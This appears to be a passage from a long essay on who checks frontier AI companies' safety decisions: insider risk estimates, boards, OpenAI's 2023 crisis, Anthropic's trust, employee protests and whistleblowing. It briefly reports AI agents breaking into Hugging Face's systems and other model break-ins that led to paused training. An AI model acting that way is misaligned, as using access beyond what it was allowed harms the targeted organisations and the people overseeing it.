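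Interviews with people closer to the companies' decisions suggest the opposite. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who used to. Twenty called the automation of AI research, which could let AI speed up its own improvement, one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive progress.

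Researchers at the companies said that they discussed the subject regularly and that their leaders encouraged this, but one doctoral student said that an academic who raised it risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Academics may therefore be biased towards dismissing claims that sound like hype. Some sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Only 25 of the 182 people invited were interviewed, so their answers may not be typical of either group.

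### Insiders who see high risks and carry on

Some of the people with the highest risk estimates work at the companies. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the race to build more powerful AI, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes his view that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

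Outside experts give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the panel's 2050 figure, and is for a worse outcome over a shorter period. The institute also cites Amodei's 25% estimate, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

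The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Hubinger gave a personal estimate rather than a company forecast. He also works on safety, which tends to attract worried people. Still, a senior scientist and a chief executive have publicly given such numbers, so it is hard to argue that everyone at these companies plays down the danger.

Insiders who are very worried about AI could still underrate the risk of their own company's next release. Hubinger's figure covers the whole industry over ten years, whereas a safety decision concerns one model with one set of safeguards. None of these surveys asked insiders and outsiders to estimate the risk of the same release. Companies and their evaluators could collect that evidence by asking both groups before a release to forecast, for example, whether anyone will break the model's safeguards within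 a month, and then scoring the forecasts.

Insiders may also be biased about what would happen without them. Coxon argued that researchers at these companies see the hazards clearly but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Suppose an executive believes that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with their company in the race and 12% without it. By those estimates, staying makes the world safer. But if the risk without the company is really 9%, staying makes the world more dangerous, even if the 10% estimate is correct. An outsider who disputes only the 10% doesn't address the belief that the company makes the race safer, which is flattering, profitable and hard to check.

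Other insiders may judge the risks accurately but act against that judgment because most of the harm would fall on other people. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

### The space shuttle's managers and engineers

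Estimates of risk can differ widely within one organisation. In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its seven crew members. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers at NASA and its contractors gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones.

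By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to convince the government that NASA was reliable so that it would keep funding the agency. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they and their engineers hardly communicated. The first would be a bias in action and the second a bias in belief, and even Feynman, who had access to the people involved, couldn't be certain which was true.

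The shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew before the accident did little to settle the disagreement. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, 24 straight successes would still happen 79% of the time, so the record was almost as compatible with the engineers' estimate as with the managers'. Casper and colleagues note that Challenger itself had flown nine times, and that these successes helped lead people to neglect safety warnings.

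Both the managers and the engineers were insiders, so NASA already had the best information. Feynman's advantage as an outsider was that he could ask the engineers for their numbers and publish the answers without depending on NASA for a job. An outsider doing the same for an AI company might improve its decisions without estimating risk any better than its engineers.

### How companies influence what outsiders know

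Outsiders' independence is worth less if AI companies influence the evidence outsiders rely on. Casper and colleagues argue that the published evidence on AI already favours the companies. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn much from the failure.

This problem may grow if companies stop releasing their most capable models. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models internal once they could do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. Outsiders would then see less of the most capable models, which would raise their standard deviation in the earlier example.

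Companies also conduct and fund much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it covered had worked for or received money from large technology companies. They also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found values connected with performance far more often than users' rights or ethical principles.

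Such ties affect which questions researchers study, even if every paper is honest. A laboratory can measure a model's score on a standard test in an afternoon, but finding out how the model affects its users may take years and require data from the company. If few people study a risk, there will be little evidence for it, and a company can accurately say that the evidence is weak. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation.

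A 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies, but the article may still be right. None of this proves that industry money has changed researchers' conclusions about AI.

Shared funding and evidence do make outsiders' errors less likely to be independent of insiders'. In the earlier example, averaging the insider's estimate with an unbiased outsider's improved the score from 13 to 9.5. If the outsider has half the insider's bias, the average scores 12.3, barely an improvement. If the outsider has the same bias as the insider, the average scores 16.25, and the company would have done better to rely on its insider alone.

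## Boards, trusts and foundations

Directors see more of a company's evidence than almost any outsider does, and unlike the company's safety staff, they can overrule its chief executive. But most directors have other jobs, meet only a few times a year and get most of their information about the company from the executives they oversee.

### How a board can intervene

The board's greatest power is to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but dismissal is too drastic for most safety decisions. A director who wants another month of testing before a launch will rarely want to remove the chief executive to get it, and the chief executive knows that.

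Directors therefore need easier ways to object. They can require their approval for certain decisions, such as releasing a model above a danger threshold or making any change to the safety framework. Approval in advance is a stronger check than a right to reverse a release, because the company can't release the model until the directors are satisfied.

A whole board can't follow every evaluation, so boards delegate detailed work to committees. A safety committee can meet more often, hire its own experts and question engineers without their managers in the room. Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers for their own estimates of the risk after the Challenger disaster. A safety committee could ask a company's engineers for theirs before a model launch.

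Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own procedures. They usually report to a committee of the board, which should also control the hiring and firing of their chief, so that executives can't hide an unfavorable report or punish its author. At an AI company, they could check whether staff ran every test the framework requires, whether the system for monitoring AI agents covers all of them, and whether the summary that directors received matches the raw results. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, which Anthropic chose for its IPO, does not.

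An auditor is better at finding a skipped test than at deciding whether safeguards are good enough. If executives ran every test but misjudged the results, an auditor checking their procedures might find no problems.

### What courts expect of directors

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health care company that had agreed to pay about $250 million over allegedly illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. But he thought only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable, and he called such a claim possibly the hardest to win in company law. Later courts held that directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set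 up such a system, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a rare case in which shareholders suing directors for poor oversight survived a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015, three people died after eating its products, which were contaminated with listeria, and the company recalled all its products. Managers had known of earlier positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this insufficient and allowed the lawsuit to proceed, because the directors themselves had made no effort to monitor the company's most important risk.

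A frontier company's board that never discussed the dangers of its models would be in a similar position. But directors can avoid Blue Bell's mistake with a committee, a regular place on the agenda and careful minutes, and still accept a very large risk. Delaware courts have been reluctant to extend the duty from illegal conduct to business risk. In 2009, a judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have protected the bank from losses on subprime mortgages. If no law forbids releasing a dangerous model, directors could argue that the release was a business risk too.

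Even when such a lawsuit succeeds, the damages normally go to the company rather than to anyone its products have hurt.

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Delaware law requires those suing to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported a $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic before its flotation. At that valuation, 2% of the shares would cost $30 billion, but the $2 million threshold lets a fairly small investment fund sue.

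Winning a suit against the directors would be much harder, because they have met their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Someone who fears dying in an AI catastrophe can't sue on that ground unless they own enough shares. When Anthropic explained why it had created its trust, it acknowledged that being a public benefit corporation allows directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

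### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had unusual freedom to put safety ahead of profit. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the for-profit business, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien, 2023) and that this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities (Fortune, 2023). It gave the public no example of what he had concealed. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,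 as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the announcement. Microsoft and other large investors wanted him back. By Monday, Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them.

This made it much easier for the staff to threaten to leave. In a letter that Monday, they told the directors that they might move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The directors may have been right about a nonprofit's duty to humanity, but this argument was unlikely to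 win over employees. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the crisis had put in doubt. Loyalty, anger at an unexplained decision and money all gave them reasons to sign, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

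It remains unclear how far the dismissal was about safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board had made interim chief executive during the crisis, said that it had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. Toner later gave an account that links the breakdown in trust to safety. She said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Without information it can trust, a board can't oversee safety, even if no particular model is in dispute.

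More evidence came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. In October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, much of it based on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati testified in May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, reports that she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked, she said she did not believe he was telling the truth.

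The jury rejected Musk's claims later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. Much of this testimony might never have become public if Musk, who owns a rival company, hadn't sued.

By these accounts the directors had poor information, though Sutskever's memo gave them enough to act on. They had a motive to object and the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lacked the practical power to make the decision last. An AI company depends on a few hundred people whom its competitors would gladly hire, and if those people leave together, the directors keep control of a company that has lost most of its value. The board made things worse by acting without publishing its evidence, preparing its staff or finding a successor who would support it. A better-prepared board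 might have prevailed, but it would still have faced the threat of staff leaving together.

### When a check backfires

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think that directors who can override investors for the sake of a mission may harm it. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, according to the summary of their paper in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

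In 2021, those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the firm that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension fund money from Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

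Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats, several researchers who cared about safety left, and Altman is still in charge. He concludes that safety at OpenAI has probably suffered, but that is hard to establish because nobody knows what the company would have done if the board had not acted. Fried and Reiter also have only three companies to study, and the third, Anthropic, has not yet faced such a conflict. Still, both failures had a similar cause. The directors could make a decision that cost other people billions, and those people had ways to fight back.

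### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business through its power to appoint every director. Under the company's agreement with two state attorneys general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own framework would allow it.

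The committee can therefore stop a release, which few other bodies in the industry can do. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to wait until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded safeguards, because its proceedings were confidential. An unused veto can still work if executives fix problems because they expect the committee to object, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether this is happening or the committee simply approves everything.

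The veto also depends on the company bringing decisions to the committee and giving it accurate information. If Murati's account is right, an executive nearly got a model past an earlier safety board just by saying that it didn't need review. The power to block a release doesn't address dangers that arise before it, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in mid-2026.

Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so the directors are mostly supervising themselves. Kolter is an exception. Fried told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board. Fried is concerned for investors. He thinks the present directors are unlikely to do anything drastic, but that their successors could use the Foundation's powers as unpredictably as the directors did in 2023. People outside the company who are concerned about safety worry instead that the directors may be too comfortable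 with management to use those powers at all.

The Foundation also owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the reorganisation, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It can give away more money if OpenAI does well, so even directors who seek no personal gain have a reason to dislike an expensive delay.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's structure came out of a series of compromises between its nonprofit origins and its need for money, whereas Anthropic designed its structure in advance. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public offering, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic has five classes of shares, which carry different financial and voting rights.

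| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
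| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust can fill four of the seven seats on the board, and the founders' share determines the other three. The trust's directors therefore have a majority only if it fills all four of its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, on the eve of the flotation, one of those four had been empty since a director resigned in May. The three directors the trust had chosen sat alongside Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and an investors' representative. Dario Amodei had the casting vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others during those months.

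The trustees elect their colleagues to one-year terms. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October 2026, with a fifth seat vacant: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. All are experienced, but none became known for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, whose case for outside oversight came up earlier, was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 for a government job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than one for AI safety.

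Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But in August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he favored the company while he was a trustee, but trustees who think they might later work for Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove that incentive.

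Besides sending the trustees its Risk Reports, Anthropic must warn them before certain major steps. According to loops, these include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning gives the trust time to act through its directors. Anthropic calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the trustees can seldom stop anything themselves. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Yet *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic denies in the prospectus that trustees have any authority over daily management or strategy.

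Trustees who oppose a release have to persuade the executives or the directors, except when they can withhold approval from a Risk Report that relies on the danger from competitors' models. If persuasion fails, they can replace directors, and the new directors can replace the chief executive. That could take weeks, so it is a better remedy for a pattern of bad decisions than for a single launch.

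Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and press reports credit the trustees with some influence over that decision. If the reports are right, the trustees' advice can matter even when they can't enforce it. But Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to be careful with such a model, so it is hard to know whether it would have acted differently without the trustees.

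### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Reports before the flotation put the required majority at 85% of voting power. The company can also go to court to enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public can't enforce the terms in court, although the trust exists for humanity's benefit.

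Fried considers the shareholders' power to end the trust the best feature of Anthropic's design, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company in the direction they prefer without going too far. This should prevent a conflict like the one at Ben & Jerry's. But the most important safety decisions may be the ones that cost investors most, and a trust that backs down whenever investors object strongly enough can prevail only on decisions that cost them less.

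The flotation changed who can overrule the trustees. Because the founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote, public shareholders can't form an 85% majority, or any majority, without them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside investors have therefore lost most of their leverage over the trust, while the people who run the company have gained some. This protects the trustees from shareholders who want faster profits, but makes them a weaker check on the founders.

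The founders vote as a group, and any four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1% (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of them can't agree, the 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders lose this voting power once the group has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. After that, according to KSL, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for a new owner to replace the board quickly.

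Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL named its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither man works for Anthropic. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

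### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic's board unanimously approved dropping the company's commitment to pause when safeguards weren't ready. The policy then in force required board approval and consultation with the trust for such a change.

Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can do less safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument. If a six-month pause by one company delayed dangerous AI by only a week because competitors kept going, the pause would achieve little and the company would lose much of its influence.

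Critics reply that competition was already fierce in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical history of the policy, describes the change as the last of several steps. In October 2024, the company had replaced some numerical danger thresholds with vaguer descriptions. Within a week, SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 ("moderate") to 1.9 ("weak"), and a year later it lowered the score to 1.7. The essay emphasises that Anthropic was worth more each time it loosened its policy. The company's valuation was rising anyway, so this is weak evidence of a motive, but a pause did become more expensive as the company grew.

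The critics' more basic point is that a company doesn't need a rule to make it pause when pausing would do it little harm. The commitment was supposed to bind Anthropic when rivals were close behind and stopping would hurt, and Anthropic gave rivals as its reason for dropping it. Because of the policy's escape clause, the directors didn't break a promise, but they showed that such a commitment lasts only as long as the board wants it to.

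One unanimous vote doesn't show whether the directors are a real check on the executives. They may have examined the argument closely and found it convincing, as some outside experts largely did. They may also have demanded changes before the vote, or discouraged executives from proposing something worse. But directors who largely share the executives' outlook would probably have voted the same way. Publishing the directors' reasons, and any objections from the trustees, would help outsiders judge.

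Anthropic can still decide to hold back, and it delayed training its next model in November 2026. But the executives made that choice, and the directors no longer have a rule to enforce if the executives choose differently next time.

### Where founders control the votes

Directors have less leverage at some of Anthropic's competitors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Directors at these companies have the same legal duties as any others, and they can resign in public, but a founder with most of the votes can usually replace directors who oppose him.

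Such control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. This control can help safety, because a founder whom investors can't dismiss is free to give up profits for it, but safety then depends on that founder's judgement. At Anthropic, the founders have a majority of the general vote but can't choose most of the directors. Neither Alphabet nor Meta has a comparable trust.

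After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to it.

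## Employees

A founder with most of the votes can replace a director who opposes him, but he can't easily replace several hundred researchers. They also run the tests and read the logs, so they often learn of a danger before the board does. An employee who thinks a safety decision is wrong can argue against it inside the company, tell someone outside, or leave.

### Why companies listen to their staff

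Few people know how to build a frontier model, and companies compete hard for them. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes departures from the startup, Thinking Machines, in January 2026 as part of a "cutthroat struggle for AI talent". A researcher with other offers risks less by objecting, and a company that would need months to replace them has a reason to listen. OpenAI's staff used this leverage in November 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back. They were opposing a board that had complained of his lack of candour, so employees with scarce skills may not always use their power to push for caution.

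Equity weakens employees' leverage. Researchers receive much of their pay in shares that they earn over several years, and they lose the unearned part if they leave early. Even a successful objection can cost them money. If an engineer with $3 million in shares wins a delay that lowers the company's value by 5%, she loses $150,000. Anthropic's flotation should reduce this incentive to stay quiet for some of its staff, because they can sell listed shares and invest the money elsewhere.

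Most employees also see only part of a decision. Someone who prepares training data may know nothing about the weapons tests. At least 200 people at Anthropic receive the unredacted Risk Report, but Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted about 5,600 employees on LinkedIn in July 2026. The others depend on what colleagues tell them. Companies have good reasons to restrict dangerous information, but doing so leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake.

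AI may erode employees' remaining leverage. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. A company in that position can lose many programmers before its work slows. The few people who direct the models may become more valuable for a while, but a company can satisfy or dismiss a few people more easily than a few thousand.

### Arguing inside

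An employee who objects in a meeting can use confidential evidence freely, and executives can change their plans without public embarrassment. William Saunders and his colleagues won a commitment from OpenAI this way before it finished its Preparedness Framework. But executives don't have to act on such objections. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he spent two months trying to prevent the deal Google signed in April 2026, which lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks.

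Employees who object may also lose their jobs, and they will struggle to prove why. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the discrimination. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this in itself is a warning to the remaining staff.

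Staff who object together are harder to punish, and executives have to consider how many of them might resign. The best-known success was at Google in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. The protest therefore had more effect on Google than on the Pentagon's programme. Google removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025.

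The classified deal of April 2026 went further than Maven, since it allowed "any lawful purpose", yet the protest against it failed. Close to 600 employees signed an open letter, later rising to around 1,000. Google's leaders replied that the company "proudly" works with the military. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former staff what had changed. One former employee, who had resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and said that after 2018 Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise. A current researcher said that many colleagues hadn't heard about the deal, and that automation was making this kind of protest harder as companies cut staff.

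The 2026 signatories also made up a much smaller share of the workforce of Google's parent company, about half a percent compared with almost 5% for the Maven petitioners. Several competitors had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have cost Google business without keeping AI out of classified networks.

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees eventually signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same uses, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company made a similar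 appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

The day after the first letter appeared, Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026)). But within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, OpenAI signed its own deal, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

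Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance and Google's did not. Pressure from staff may have contributed to that difference, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT at the time. Neither company refused the Pentagon as the signatories had asked.

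### A statement that employers endorsed

"Pacing the Frontier" involved more of the industry's leaders. Employees of several frontier companies published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down immediately.

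In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day. By September there were more than 1,300, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz quotes an early estimate that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed.

The signatories turned to government because, they said, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that staff from such bitter rivals agreed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The request also suited their employers, since it required nothing of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma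 as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The statement is better evidence of what staff and executives both believe than of staff restraining executives.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, complained that the wording was too soft. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz defends the vagueness because it let people sign despite disagreeing about how large the risk is. On the first day, 267 of the signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have feared for their careers.

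The employees had asked government to act. In September, the legislators who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing themselves, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, partly in response to the employees' statement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Yet on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

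### Telling someone outside

An employee who can't persuade the company may know someone outside who could overrule it. But the confidentiality terms that protect a company's secrets can also stop employees from warning outsiders. In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

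That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who go public when other routes fail. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried them weren't illegal. OpenAI released former staff from most of the non-disparagement terms. California later required large AI companies to provide an anonymous channel, though a narrower one than the signatories wanted.

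Contact with outsiders can be risky even when it is part of the job. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three critics of the company. Wang's case involved an executive's email, which she says she opened by accident and reported within minutes.

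OpenAI says that Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers it fired, broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers reply that they acted within their roles and that the company was writing the investigation's rules as it went along. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for anyone else to judge.

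Staff who can't tell what the rules allow will probably share less than they could. That would especially hurt embedded evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. A clear explanation would help even if the company had good reasons to fire the researchers.

### What whistleblower law protects

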